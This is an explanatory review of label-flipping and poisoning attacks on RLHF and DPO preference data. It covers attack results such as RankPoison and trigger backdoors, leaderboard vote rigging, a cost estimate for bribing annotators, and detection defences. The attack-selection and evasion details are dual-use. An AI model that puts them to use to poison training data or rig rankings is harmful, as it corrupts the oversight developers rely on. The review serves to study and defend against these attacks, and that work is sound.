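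1. Find the pairs in which the annotator preferred the shorter answer, since flipping these rewards length.
2. Among them, keep the pairs whose two answers get the most similar scores from a clean reward model, up to 25% of the dataset. Flipping these should do the least damage to safety.
3. Flip the pairs with the largest difference in length, up to 5% of the dataset.

The experiment used LLaMA-7B and the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, in which annotators had marked the less harmful answer in each pair. According to the paper, the dataset has 330,000 pairs, so 5% is about 16,500 flips if all the pairs went into training. The researchers used the flipped labels for RLHF.

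The average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens, and the attacked model wrote a longer answer than the clean one on 73.1% of test prompts. With the same number of random flips, the average was 74 tokens, and the model wrote a longer answer than the clean one on 57.1% of prompts. The random flips also came from pairs in which the shorter answer had won, so they too favored longer answers. Random flips drawn from all pairs would probably have shown a larger gap.

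RankPoison was also harder to notice than random flips. An automatic moderation model classified 7.4% of the clean model's answers as harmful, compared with 9.9% after RankPoison and 13.7% after random flips.

The clean reward model gave the longer answer a higher score in 41.5% of test pairs, and the attacked one did so in 50.2%. The attack had removed a mild preference for short answers without creating a strong bias towards length, and this was enough to make the language model's answers 36% longer.

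Wang, Wu and colleagues also varied the flip rate from 1% to 20% in *On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*. In the first version of the paper, they reported that the attack failed at 1% and needed at least 3%, or about 9,900 flips. The effect also weakened above 5%. They attribute the weakening to the second step, which leaves a fixed pool of pairs. As the number of flips approaches the size of the pool, the attacker must accept pairs with smaller differences in length.

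The 3% figure is specific to this method of lengthening answers. When the researchers left out the second step and flipped 5%, the average answer reached 116 tokens, but 16.7% of answers were harmful. An attacker who didn't mind making the model less safe might therefore need fewer flips.

The choice of target also made a large difference. In another test, the researchers flipped 5% of the labels to favour answers with more exclamation marks. The frequency of exclamation marks in the model's answers rose from 1.7% to 76.3%, a much larger change than the one in length.

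### Narrower targets and lower rates

In 2024, two groups reported success with much lower flip rates. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, gave the attacker a specific set of outcomes to promote or demote, such as particular answers, instead of a general habit. They tried two ways of choosing labels:

- A gradient method treats the labels as adjustable numbers, works out how changing each one would affect the trained reward model's view of the target, and then converts the result back into whole flips.
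- A ranking method flips the pairs whose answers most resemble the target. It needs no calculation of how training will respond.

They tested both methods on simulated robots, Atari games, product recommendations and safety training for LLaMA-7B. In many cases, the better method succeeded almost every time with 1% to 10% of the labels flipped. In the safety test, 0.3% was enough for a success rate of nearly 100%. In a dataset of 50,000 pairs, that would be 150 labels. The flips also significantly affected language models trained with the resulting reward model. Several existing defences made almost no difference in the safety test.

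The ranking method was often as good as the gradient method and sometimes much better. Much of the gap between 0.3% and RankPoison's 3% is probably because few honest labels involve any given handful of specific answers, whereas answer length varies in nearly every pair. However, the two studies also measured success differently.

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) studied DPO in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* They used three models of about 7 billion parameters (Llama, Mistral and Gemma) and found that poisoning 0.5% of the data could make a model behave harmfully. They compare this with backdoor attacks on training with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning method for RLHF, which require at least 4%. In a dataset of 160,000 pairs, 0.5% is 800 pairs and 4% is 6,400.

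Since DPO and RLHF have the same optimal model in theory, a gap this large must come from how training works in practice or from differences between the attacks. *RLHFPoison* suggests that its attack is less effective because flipped labels affect the language model only through the reward model, a stage that DPO skips. The 0.5% figure also needs care, because a backdoor attacker must edit prompts as well as labels if the trigger isn't already in the dataset.

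*PoisonBench* (2024) later covered a broader range of models and targets, testing 22 models in eight scenarios. It studied poisoned preference data in general, not only label flips. The effect had a log-linear relationship with the share of poisoned data, so it changed gradually rather than starting at a particular rate. RankPoison's apparent threshold between 1% and 3% may therefore be due more to that attack and how the researchers measured it than to RLHF.

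### Making the 5% attack cheaper

Kusaka and colleagues started with RankPoison's 5% attack and used PCM, their linear-programming method, to look for a smaller set of flips that would have the same effect on the reward model. They then trained three language models with DPO on the original labels, the attacked labels and PCM's labels. This training changed the whole network, whereas PCM treats the features as fixed.

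The table gives N/d, the number of pairs divided by the number of features. Extra length is the average increase in length over the clean model's answer to the same prompt. The flip counts are calculated from the reported percentages.

| Dataset | Model | N/d | Flips before PCM | Flips after PCM | Saving | Extra length before | Extra length after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-2-13b | 14 | 3,700 | 3,390 | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |
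| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-2-7b | 18 | 3,700 | 3,300 | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Phi-3.5-mini | 24 | 3,700 | 3,200 | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama-2-13b | 31 | 8,040 | 6,430 | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama-2-7b | 39 | 8,040 | 5,640 | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
| HH-RLHF | Phi-3.5-mini | 52 | 8,040 | 5,600 | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |

The saving rises with N/d in every row, as the theory predicts. On a third dataset, Social-Reasoning-RLHF, PCM saved nothing. After Kusaka and colleagues set aside a fifth of that dataset for testing, it had only 3,056 training pairs, fewer than the 3,072 features of even the smallest model.

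The attacker still had to flip thousands of labels, and some of the effect disappeared. In the last row, PCM removed 30% of the flips, but the extra length fell by half. If PCM's assumptions had held, the effect would have stayed the same. Kusaka and colleagues don't compare PCM with RankPoison at the same number of flips, so an attacker might have done as well or better by running RankPoison at 3.5%.

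The other changes in length are harder to interpret. On PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13b wrote longer answers with fewer flips, which the theory doesn't predict either. On HH-RLHF, the standard errors for the two Llama models under the original attack were 36 and 55 percentage points, so the apparent declines could be chance. The measure is part of the problem, because a single prompt can dominate the average. If the clean model answers a prompt with 2 tokens and the attacked model with 200, that prompt counts as an increase of 9,900%.

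### The main results together

| Study | Data and model | Labels flipped | How the attacker chose them | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and Abusaqer | 8,000 MNIST images, logistic regression | 1,600 (20%) | At random | Accuracy fell from 90.1% to 83.0% |
| Khan and Abusaqer | 8,000 MNIST images, random forest | 1,600 (20%) | At random | Accuracy fell from 94.8% to 94.0% |
| Dahme | 9,600 vehicle sounds, small neural network | 48 (0.5%) | At random among trucks | 95.7% of trucks classified as cars, overall accuracy unchanged |
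| El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi | MNIST and CIFAR-10, linear classifier and small network | A fixed share of each round's labels | By their effect on the current gradient | Generally lower accuracy than with random flips |
| *RLHFPoison* | PKU-SafeRLHF, LLaMA-7B | About 16,500 (5%) | By length, avoiding damage to safety | Longer answers on 73.1% of prompts |
| Wu and colleagues | Safety comparisons, LLaMA-7B | 0.3% | By gradient or similarity to the target | Nearly 100% success on the target |
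| Pathmanathan and colleagues | DPO on three models of about 7 billion parameters | 0.5% of data poisoned | Several methods | Harmful behaviour |
| Kusaka and colleagues | HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | About 5,600 (3.5%) | PCM applied to RankPoison | Answers 27% longer, against 55% with 8,040 flips |

The percentages in the third column can't be used to rank the models by vulnerability. Dahme's 0.5% amounts to a quarter of the attacked class, while the 5% in *RLHFPoison* is a share of all the pairs that provide evidence about length. Only the Khan and Abusaqer rows differ in nothing but the model.

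### Why a backdoor can need a near-constant number

Backdoors planted in pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of raw text, instead required about 250 poisoned documents whatever the size of the model or dataset. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, using models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a finished model. Earlier studies of pretraining had assumed that the attacker controls a percentage of the data.

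As with a rare topic, extra clean data doesn't help against a trigger attack, because the trigger hardly ever occurs in that data. It does help against an attack that teaches a model to prefer long answers, since every honest label that favours a short answer counteracts the flipped ones.

Souly and colleagues also injected whole documents, so their 250 documents can't be converted into a number of label flips. An attacker who can only flip labels has to use a trigger that is already in the dataset, and a word that occurs in many prompts also appears with many unflipped labels.

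*RLHFPoison* tested this with the word "How", flipping only pairs whose question contained it, again at a rate of 5%. The attacked model wrote longer answers than the clean one on 70.2% of test questions with the word, but also on 54.4% of those without it. The average answer grew by 16 tokens with the trigger and 9 without, so much of the effect also appeared on ordinary questions. A rarer word would leave fewer correct labels to counteract the flipped ones, but also fewer pairs to flip.

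### Larger models, worse behaviour and less-informed attackers

The largest model in these flip counts has 13 billion parameters, and the language models all date from 2024 or earlier. Two papers from 2026, *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* and *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, report label-flip experiments on log-linear models and, in one case, a network with eight hidden units. These experiments don't show how many flips it would take to change a newer or larger language model.

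We have little reason to expect size alone to protect a model. *PoisonBench* found that larger models weren't always more resistant and that the effect of size varied by model family. Souly and colleagues needed about as many poisoned documents for their largest model as for their smallest. RankPoison also beat random flips on LLaMA-13B. In the PCM tests, the number of flips could be reduced less for larger models, but every attack started from the same 5%, so the results don't show whether larger models require more flips.

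Most of the detailed results also concern mild changes. Annotators who compare answers for safety have no strong views about length or exclamation marks, so their honest labels do little to counteract an attacker's flips. They consistently reject instructions for building a weapon, so teaching a model to give such instructions generally should take more flips than teaching it to ramble. However, the lowest rates in the table, 0.3% and 0.5%, come from attacks on safety. A narrow harmful target may therefore require fewer flips than a broad harmless one, but no experiment here compares the two on the same data and model.

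The attackers in these studies usually know more than a real one would. RankPoison needs the whole preference dataset, PCM also needs the model's features, and El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's attacker sees the weights in every round. Attackers can find substitutes for some of this knowledge. *RLHFPoison* also tested a public moderation model in place of the clean reward model, and the attack worked slightly better, with longer answers on 75.7% of prompts. Wu and colleagues' ranking method can work from the similarity between answers. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi suggest that an attacker who can't see the weights could train a substitute model on the examples they control, though they expect this to weaken the attack.

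Access to the pairs is harder to replace. An annotator who labels a random 10% of the 330,000 pairs would see only about 1,650 of the 16,500 that RankPoison flipped. Flipping all of those would corrupt 0.5% of the dataset, less than the 1% at which RankPoison failed. To flip more, the annotator would have to choose pairs with smaller differences in length or pairs whose flipping would do more damage to safety.

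## Observations from deployed systems: who can flip labels and what has been seen

Spammers were flipping labels in a working e-mail filter by 2011, and a Google researcher described similar organised attempts in 2018. There appears to be no public case of anyone reversing preference labels to steer a commercial language model. The closest evidence concerns websites where visitors vote on which of two models answered better, and almost all of it comes from simulations.

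### Spam reported as "not spam"

Webmail providers let users correct the spam filter by reporting a message in the spam folder as "not spam". The provider can treat the report as a label, so a spammer who controls enough accounts can relabel spam as legitimate mail.

Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, studied four months of voting data from a large email provider and found that spammers had taken over ordinary users' accounts and used bots to vote "not spam" on spam those accounts received. The false votes let the spammers' computers send spam for longer. The researchers grouped accounts that behaved alike and identified 1.1 million that were potentially compromised, with a false positive rate of 0.17%.

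Bursztein (2018) reports in *Attacks against machine learning* that spammers made at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's spam filter between late November 2017 and early 2018 by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate. Some of the most advanced spam groups tried this regularly. Bursztein doesn't say how many false reports they sent or whether any of the attempts changed what the filter let through, so this is good evidence that people try to flip labels but not that they succeed.

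Bursztein recommends limiting how many training examples each user can contribute. This reduces the number of labels a single account can flip, but it helps much less against an attacker who controls a million accounts.

### Wrong labels on shared malware

People upload suspicious files to VirusTotal, which shows them the verdicts of many antivirus programs. Developers of malware detectors use these verdicts as training labels. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes an incident in which an unknown person used a tool to generate many altered copies of a sample from a common ransomware family. The copies were uploaded to VirusTotal, and several antivirus vendors classified them as that ransomware even though most wouldn't run. The security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of the family and traced it to the uploads.

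MITRE lists this case as poisoned training data, but the attacker injected data rather than flipping labels. AVID (2023), another public database of AI failures, files the same case under "ingest poisoning". Neither database reports how much any detector got worse.

In a laboratory test, Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (*Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, 2026) added disguised malware to a detector's training data and labelled it harmless. At a poisoning rate of 2.85%, the share of malware the detector caught fell from 94.7% to 86.0%. Performance stayed stable when the added files had correct labels, so the wrong labels caused the damage. However, the detector's false-alarm rate also fell, from 3.2% to 0.9%, and its ability to rank malware above harmless files hardly changed. Much of the loss therefore came from a stricter threshold, which the operator could lower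 again.

An attacker can also cause a false label without changing the stored labels directly. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Trust under siege*, inserted tiny malicious patterns into harmless Android apps so that antivirus programs would label them as malware. This was a demonstration, and it wasn't pure label flipping because the researchers also edited the apps. But the same approach could work wherever a machine assigns the labels, including when a language model judges preference pairs.

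### Poisoning that adds content

Many well-known poisoning cases involve no labels. In 2016, users of the message board 4chan taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce abuse by sending it abusive messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours. Artists and website owners who plant misleading material for web scrapers also add content rather than changing labels, as do companies that write marketing material for AI systems to quote. *数据攻防战里的矛与盾* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), an article in *China Youth Daily*, describes how a drug company could use such marketing material to get its products recommended when people ask an AI system about an illness.

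The definition of *Poison Training Data* in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue covers changes to either data or labels, so a count of incidents in the catalogue doesn't show how many involved flipped labels.

### Who supplies preference labels

Public evidence about who supplies preference labels is very uneven, and it is thinnest for paid annotators, who often work for an outside vendor. Developers rarely publish how many annotators they catch guessing or cheating, and vendors have little reason to do so. Outsiders therefore can't reliably estimate how much fraud there is in commercial preference data.

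The best evidence that people abuse user ratings comes from products other than chatbots. In 2017, a group of 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to push it down the rankings in Google's and Apple's app stores. Bursztein, who reports the case, also found a black-market post about using Google's feedback systems against a competitor. People could abuse ratings of a chatbot's answers in the same way.

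Chatbot Arena is the best-known public voting site. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site then reveals their names and uses the vote in a public ranking. Anyone can vote, so both careless and dishonest votes are a problem. *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* (2025) reports that Zhao and colleagues showed that inserting as little as 10% adversarial or low-quality votes can move a model by up to five places.

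Intruders could also flip labels. In 2020, a misconfigured server let an outside researcher register for access to the private code of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company. The code contained keys to storage that held 70,000 video samples. MITRE notes that someone with access to the training data could have made the system misclassify faces. The researcher did not do this, but an attacker could have found the same keys.

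### How few votes change a ranking

Chatbot Arena also uses the Bradley–Terry formula, so results about rigged votes are relevant to preference data. However, its ranking is much simpler than a reward model because it gives each language model a single score instead of scoring every answer.

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, looked for small sets of votes whose reversal would change the top-ranked model. They estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, picked the most influential votes and recalculated the ranking to check the result.

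| Comparisons | Number | Removals needed | Flips needed | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 5 | 3 | 0.005% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 49,938 | 9 | 6 | 0.01% |
| Vision Arena | 29,849 | 50 | 25 | 0.08% |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 179 | 12 | 0.11% |
| MT-Bench | 3,355 | 92 | 46 | 1.37% |

Flipping a vote is the same as removing it and adding the opposite one, so an attacker usually needs about half as many flips as removals. WebDev Arena is an exception, possibly because the search missed a smaller set of removals. All these counts are upper bounds on the minimum.

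Three flips are enough in the first row because the top two models were almost tied. But when Oyarhoseini and colleagues required the new order to be clear after accounting for the margins of error, changing the order took 13 times as many votes on average.

A ranking can be this fragile without any attacker. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) changed the top model on Chatbot Arena by removing 0.003% of the votes. Rankings from MT-Bench were much more stable, and they think this is probably because it uses expert annotators and carefully written prompts. Rankings based on human votes and those based on AI judgments were about equally fragile.

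### Rigging new votes

An ordinary visitor to a voting-based leaderboard can cast new votes but can't reverse other people's. Since the site hides the models' names, an attacker first has to work out which model wrote each answer. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) reports doing this with more than 95% accuracy for most models, using a simple classifier that counts the words in an answer.

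In a simulated attack, the attacker voted only when the target model appeared. Moving a model from second place to first took 696 votes, or 3.5% of the votes it already had. Moving another from fifth to first took 3,127 votes, or 6.6% of its existing total. But the site picks the models at random, so the attacker had to submit about 45,000 prompts in the first case and 206,000 in the second. Limits on how many prompts a visitor can send therefore make this attack much harder.

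*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker can use nearly every prompt to promote a target model. If a rival ranks just above the target, a vote against the rival lowers its score even when the target isn't one of the two models on screen. Votes between two other models can also help, because the formula fits all the scores together. In simulations based on 1.7 million past votes, 20,000 rigged votes raised the target models by about 10 places on average, compared with 4 when the attacker voted only on the target. Hundreds of votes produced smaller gains. The target models started around 92nd out of 129, so these results don't show how many votes it would take to reach the top.

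All these experiments used copies of the voting data, and none affected the real ranking. They measured changes to rankings, not to trained models. If a developer trained a reward model on the site's votes, the rigged votes would become false preference labels. But votes chosen to promote one model in the ranking wouldn't necessarily be the best ones for changing another model's behaviour.

### What 8,040 flips would take

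In the experiments on HH-RLHF, the original attack flipped 5% of 160,800 pairs, or 8,040 labels. Lambert puts the price of a human comparison at a dollar or more, so the developer would pay at least $8,040 for those labels. An annotator who flips them on their own initiative spends nothing and still gets paid.

An outsider would have to recruit annotators. Suppose 80 people each label 2,010 randomly assigned pairs, with one label per pair, and the attacker pays each recruit a bribe equal to what the developer pays them for all their labels. The workforce size, random assignment and bribe are assumptions. To flip 5% of all labels, the attacker must recruit a share of the workforce equal to 5% divided by the share of their own labels that the recruits flip.

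| Share of own labels flipped | Workforce needed | Annotators | Total bribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 4 | $8,040 |
| 50% | 10% | 8 | $16,080 |
| 20% | 25% | 20 | $40,200 |
| 5% | 100% | 80 | $160,800 |

Annotators who reverse every label would be easy to spot because they would get even the obvious pairs wrong. If each flips fewer labels, they are harder to catch, but the attacker needs more annotators.

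The table also does not account for which pairs the recruits receive. On average, no more than a quarter of a recruit's pairs would be suitable for RankPoison, so the attacker would need at least 16 recruits even if each recruit flipped every suitable pair. To flip the same 8,040 pairs as in the experiment, the attacker would probably need all 80 annotators, or one person at the vendor who can edit the finished data.

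An attacker with a narrower goal could need far fewer people. In one attack on a safety dataset, flipping 0.3% of the labels was enough. At that rate, the attacker would need about 480 flips. One annotator could supply them by reversing about a quarter of their labels, but only if the 2,010 pairs they received included the right ones.

Labelling the whole dataset with an AI labeller would cost less than $1,608, and an attacker who controls the labeller wouldn't need to recruit anyone.

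### Why attacks might not come to light

A false "not spam" report is often easy to recognise, because anyone can open the message and see that it is spam, but a flipped preference label usually looks like an ordinary opinion. Suppose a developer has a second person label 200 of an annotator's pairs, and honest annotators disagree on 25% of pairs. We would expect 50 disagreements if the annotator is honest and 55 if they flip 5% of their labels at random, a difference well within normal variation. On pairs where honest opinion is evenly split, flipping a label doesn't change the expected number of disagreements.

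Even if a developer finds flipped labels, it may not tell anyone. Publishing the discovery could embarrass the developer and its vendor, and show other attackers what the developer can detect.

The lack of public cases is therefore only weak evidence that attacks are rare. It is stronger evidence against crude attacks on popular models, since millions of users would probably notice if a chatbot suddenly started giving much longer or more abusive answers. It is very weak evidence against attacks that change what a model recommends on one obscure topic.

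A statement from someone who has looked for attacks is more informative. In the January 2025 version of the paper by Huang, Nasr and colleagues, Chatbot Arena said it wasn't aware of any attempts to manipulate its ranking. The site already had bot protection and a system for detecting malicious users, and was adding logins and further checks. But such a system can miss a careful attacker. When Min and colleagues tested a similar detector in simulations, an attacker cut the detector's accuracy to 20% by casting about 20% of their votes normally, and still kept more than 85% of the gain in rank.

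## Tests of detection: finding flipped labels before training

Label sanitisation means finding suspicious labels and correcting or removing them before training. It depends on telling false labels from honest ones, unlike Trim-K, which removes high-impact pairs without trying to identify flips. Detectors have found most of the flipped labels in some image datasets, where people rarely disagree about what a picture shows. Results on preference data are weaker, partly because honest annotators often disagree.

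### False alarms from honest disagreement

Suppose a developer has 100,000 preference pairs. An attacker has flipped the labels on 1,000 of them, and another 25,000 have honest labels that go against the consensus. If the flipped labels all go against the consensus too, a rule that flags every such label will flag 26,000. Its precision, the share of flagged labels that the attacker flipped, is 1,000/26,000, or about 4%. At a dollar per human comparison, rechecking the flagged labels would cost $26,000, or $26 for each flipped label.

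The 25% is realistic if the consensus comes from a model. In *RLTHF* (2025), a model disagreed with 25% of the human labels in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in TL;DR, a dataset of comparisons between summaries. At a 20% disagreement rate, the precision would be just under 5%. Two people might disagree more or less often than a person and a model do.

A useful detector needs a very low false-alarm rate, because unflipped labels outnumber flips by 99 to 1. A detector that catches 90% of the flips and flags 5% of the unflipped labels has a precision of only 15%. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the precision rises to 48%.

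Low precision matters less if many of the false alarms are honest mistakes worth correcting anyway. *RLTHF* reversed every label that its model disagreed with and trained language models on the result with DPO. These models improved on the starting model by more than models trained on the original labels did. But this method also overwrites honest minority opinions, and a model that has learned an attacker's preference could reverse honest labels to match it.

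### Comparing a label with its neighbours

The simplest detectors assume that similar examples should have the same label. For each training example, the method of Paudice and colleagues finds the k most similar other examples (its nearest neighbours) and the most common label among them. If the fraction of neighbours with that label is at least a threshold η, the method assigns the label to the example. Suppose an invoice is labelled "spam", k is 10 and η is 0.7. If eight of its ten nearest neighbours are labelled "not spam", the method relabels the invoice "not spam".

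The method should work best on flips far from the boundary between the classes, where nearly all the neighbours have the opposite label. Near the boundary, it also changes labels that were not flipped. Paudice and colleagues expect these errors to be about equally common in both classes and therefore to do little harm.

Relabelling was tested on linear classifiers trained on 100 examples each. Flipping 20% of the labels multiplied the error rate by 2.8 on breast cancer data, 4.5 on spam and 6.0 on handwritten 1s and 7s. Relabelling brought the error rate back to about its original level on the first two datasets and slightly above it on the third. Without an attack, relabelling made the classifiers slightly worse.

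The test conditions favoured the defender. The researchers chose k using 100 validation examples that the attacker couldn't alter, the same number as in the training set. A developer with that many trusted labels could train on them instead. The researchers also set η to 0.5. With two classes, the most common label among an example's neighbours always has a share of at least 0.5, so the method gave every example its neighbours' majority label instead of picking out suspicious ones. A higher threshold changed fewer labels and protected the classifier less.

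The assumption that similar examples have the same label fits preference data less well. Two pairs can have very similar prompts and answers but different honest labels, because one annotator prefers short answers and the other prefers detailed ones.

### Ranking labels by how badly the model fits them

A model trained mostly on correct labels should have a high loss on examples with flipped labels. A developer can train a model once, remove the examples with the highest loss, and train again. This works only if the first model hasn't learned the flipped labels.

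*RLHFPoison* tested this filter against its own attack on answer length by removing the 5% of pairs with the highest penalties. The average answer fell from 86 tokens to 77, about 40% of the way to the clean model's 63. But the share of harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 12.0%. The filter probably removed honest labels about safety along with the flips, although the paper doesn't report how many of the removed labels were false. The filter also removed exactly as many pairs as the attacker had flipped, a number a real developer wouldn't know.

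Wu and colleagues tested three defences in their safety experiment, where the attacker flipped 0.3% of the labels:

- A loss filter removed the pairs with the highest penalties, 1.5 times as many as the attacker had flipped.
- A spectral filter removed pairs whose text features were statistical outliers.
- ALIBI, a method based on differential privacy, randomised the labels to limit the influence of each one and then corrected for the added noise.

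None of them made a significant difference. A fourth defence, Meta-Sift, needed too much computation to run on a language model.

ALIBI, the one defence that didn't try to identify flips, did better in most of the other experiments and was the most successful of the defences. On product recommendations, with 10% of the labels flipped, it cut the success rate of attacks that promoted a product from 100% to about 60%. For attacks that demoted a product, the rate fell to about 40%. The two filters did little there.

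Wu and colleagues attribute the weakness of the safety dataset to its many near-identical answers. An attacker can flip most of the comparisons that involve answers like the target, which leaves little evidence against the false labels. The model may then fit them well and give them low penalties.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) trains a model to predict the probability that each label is wrong. On two preference datasets with simulated flips, the predictions clearly separated the flipped labels from the others. DPO training with these predictions was more accurate than the alternatives at every flip rate tested. But the simulated flips followed the kind of probability distribution the method tries to learn, and an attacker's flips may not.

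### Estimating each label's influence

A developer could also measure how much each label helps or harms the finished model. Paudice and colleagues describe an older defence that does this one example at a time, but it is too slow for large datasets. Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining. For pair i, the estimate is

−∇L_val · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_i.

Here ℓ_i is the training penalty on pair i, L_val is the total penalty on a set of trusted comparisons, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training penalty. A positive value means that giving pair i more weight would make the model worse on the trusted comparisons.

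Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested whether influence functions can find flipped preference labels. They took 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers. In a second test, they flipped 4.17% to favour sycophantic answers, which flatter or agree with the user. They then trained a reward model based on Llama-3-8B and ranked the labels by influence. The ranking found the flips more reliably than GPT-4o or standard outlier tests did.

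The gradient for a single pair took up 160 megabytes, and the gradients for the whole training set took up 2.4 terabytes. Compressing each gradient to 256 kilobytes made the method practical for larger datasets.

But the developer has to know what kind of bias to look for. The researchers used 2,629 trusted comparisons in which the better answer was short to find flips that favoured length, and 171 in which the better answer was objective to find flips that favoured sycophancy. This method may miss flips meant to promote a certain medicine if none of the trusted comparisons concern medicines.

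The researchers also applied the method to the original HH-RLHF labels. People reviewed 100 of the labels it flagged and judged 47 of them wrong. That is a good yield for a developer who wants to correct mistakes, but it doesn't show how well the method would find an attacker's flips among those mistakes.

### An audit of label-only backdoors

A basic problem with detectors that examine a trained model is that the model has already learned from the labels they are meant to check. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) measures how much this matters using FLIP, the attack that plants a backdoor by changing only labels, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10.

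The attacker changed 1,500 labels (3%), most of them on trucks and usually to "deer". A standard image network trained on these labels classified 99.7% of test trucks as deer when the researchers added a faint wave pattern to the pictures. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by only about three percentage points. Dey and Islam repeated the attack to get dogs classified as cats, cats as dogs and cars as trucks.

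They compared two main tests, each with a variant:

- The neighbour test counts how many of an image's 20 nearest neighbours have a different label.
- The class-average test checks whether an image's features are closer to the average of another class than to the average of its own. A trimmed version recalculates each average without the 20% of images furthest from it, because flipped labels distort the averages.

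The same tests were run on features from different networks. One was trained on the attacked labels. Another was DINOv2, a public image model that a label flipper can't influence because it was trained without labels. The control had the same design as the first network but was trained on clean labels, which a real defender wouldn't have.

The table shows average precision, which summarises the precision at every cut-off. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.03 here.

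| Source of the features | Neighbour test, trucks as deer | Neighbour test, dogs as cats | Trimmed class averages, trucks as deer | Trimmed class averages, dogs as cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on attacked labels | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| DINOv2, smaller version | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| DINOv2, larger version | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Same network trained on clean labels | 0.97 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

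The choice of features mattered more than the choice of test. Training on the false labels makes the network's features useless for finding flips, because it moves the features of mislabelled dogs in among those of cats. The bottom row shows that the network's design isn't the cause.

Ranking images by training penalty has the same weakness. To catch 90% of the flips, the developer would have to delete 14,382 correctly labelled images in the truck attack and 29,393 in the dog attack. With trimmed class averages on DINOv2 features, the developer would have to delete only 69 and 2,082. A developer couldn't choose the 90% cut-off in practice, because that requires knowing which labels are false.

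Dey and Islam then deleted the suspicious images and retrained the network. They compared the class-average test with SPECTRE, which looks for outliers in the attacked network's features. FLIP's inventors recommend SPECTRE. Attack success is the share of test images of trucks or dogs bearing the wave pattern that the network puts in the attacker's chosen class.

| Attack | Defence | Images deleted | Accuracy | Attack success |
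|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks as deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Trucks as deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Trucks as deer | Trimmed class averages | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dogs as cats | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dogs as cats | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dogs as cats | Trimmed class averages | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

Both defences stopped the truck attack, but SPECTRE deleted more than three times as many images. SPECTRE also takes about two full training runs, because the developer must train on the attacked labels first. The DINOv2 audit adds only about 8% to the computation for a single run.

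Neither defence stopped the dog attack completely. The network still mistook 24.3% of the dogs with the pattern for cats, whereas one trained on clean labels would mistake 6.1%. About a quarter of the effect also survived in the attacks that passed cats off as dogs and cars off as trucks. This is probably because the classes in each pair look alike, so some false labels look plausible.

Fixed features don't improve every detector. Activation clustering splits the images with a given label into two groups and treats the smaller group as suspicious, without comparing labels. In the dog attack, it worked fairly well on the attacked network's features but worse than chance on DINOv2's. DINOv2 hasn't learned the backdoor, so its features don't group the mislabelled images together.

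### Why a good ranking can leave a bad model

Researchers usually rate detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen flipped label looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen unflipped one. Confident Learning, a standard method that finds label errors from a classifier's predicted probabilities, had an AUROC of 0.959 in the dog attack, and trimmed class averages had 0.951. But when Dey and Islam deleted the same number of images with each method and retrained the network, the attack succeeded 67.3% of the time after Confident Learning and 25.7% of the time after trimmed class averages.

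AUROC depends on the whole ranking of 50,000 images, while the developer deletes only the top 5% or so. Confident Learning ranked the images well overall but put too few images with flipped labels near the top. Dey and Islam therefore recommend judging a detector by how well the model performs after retraining.

The evidence is strongest against AUROC. Average precision ranked these two methods correctly for all four attacks. It sometimes misranked close variants of the same test, but the resulting models differed by only about three points, which is about how much repeated training runs with the same audit varied.

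The study covers one dataset, one network design and one trigger that worked. DINOv2's features also suited these images very well, and a simple neighbour vote on them classified 96.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Developers will struggle to find such a reliable reference for preferences, given that the model's labels in *RLTHF* differed from a fifth to a quarter of the human labels.

Some detectors for preference data do examine internal features. *SAFER* (2025) breaks down a reward model's internal activity into features that people can interpret, then uses them to find problematic labels. A reward model trained on attacked labels may have the same weakness as the attacked image network.

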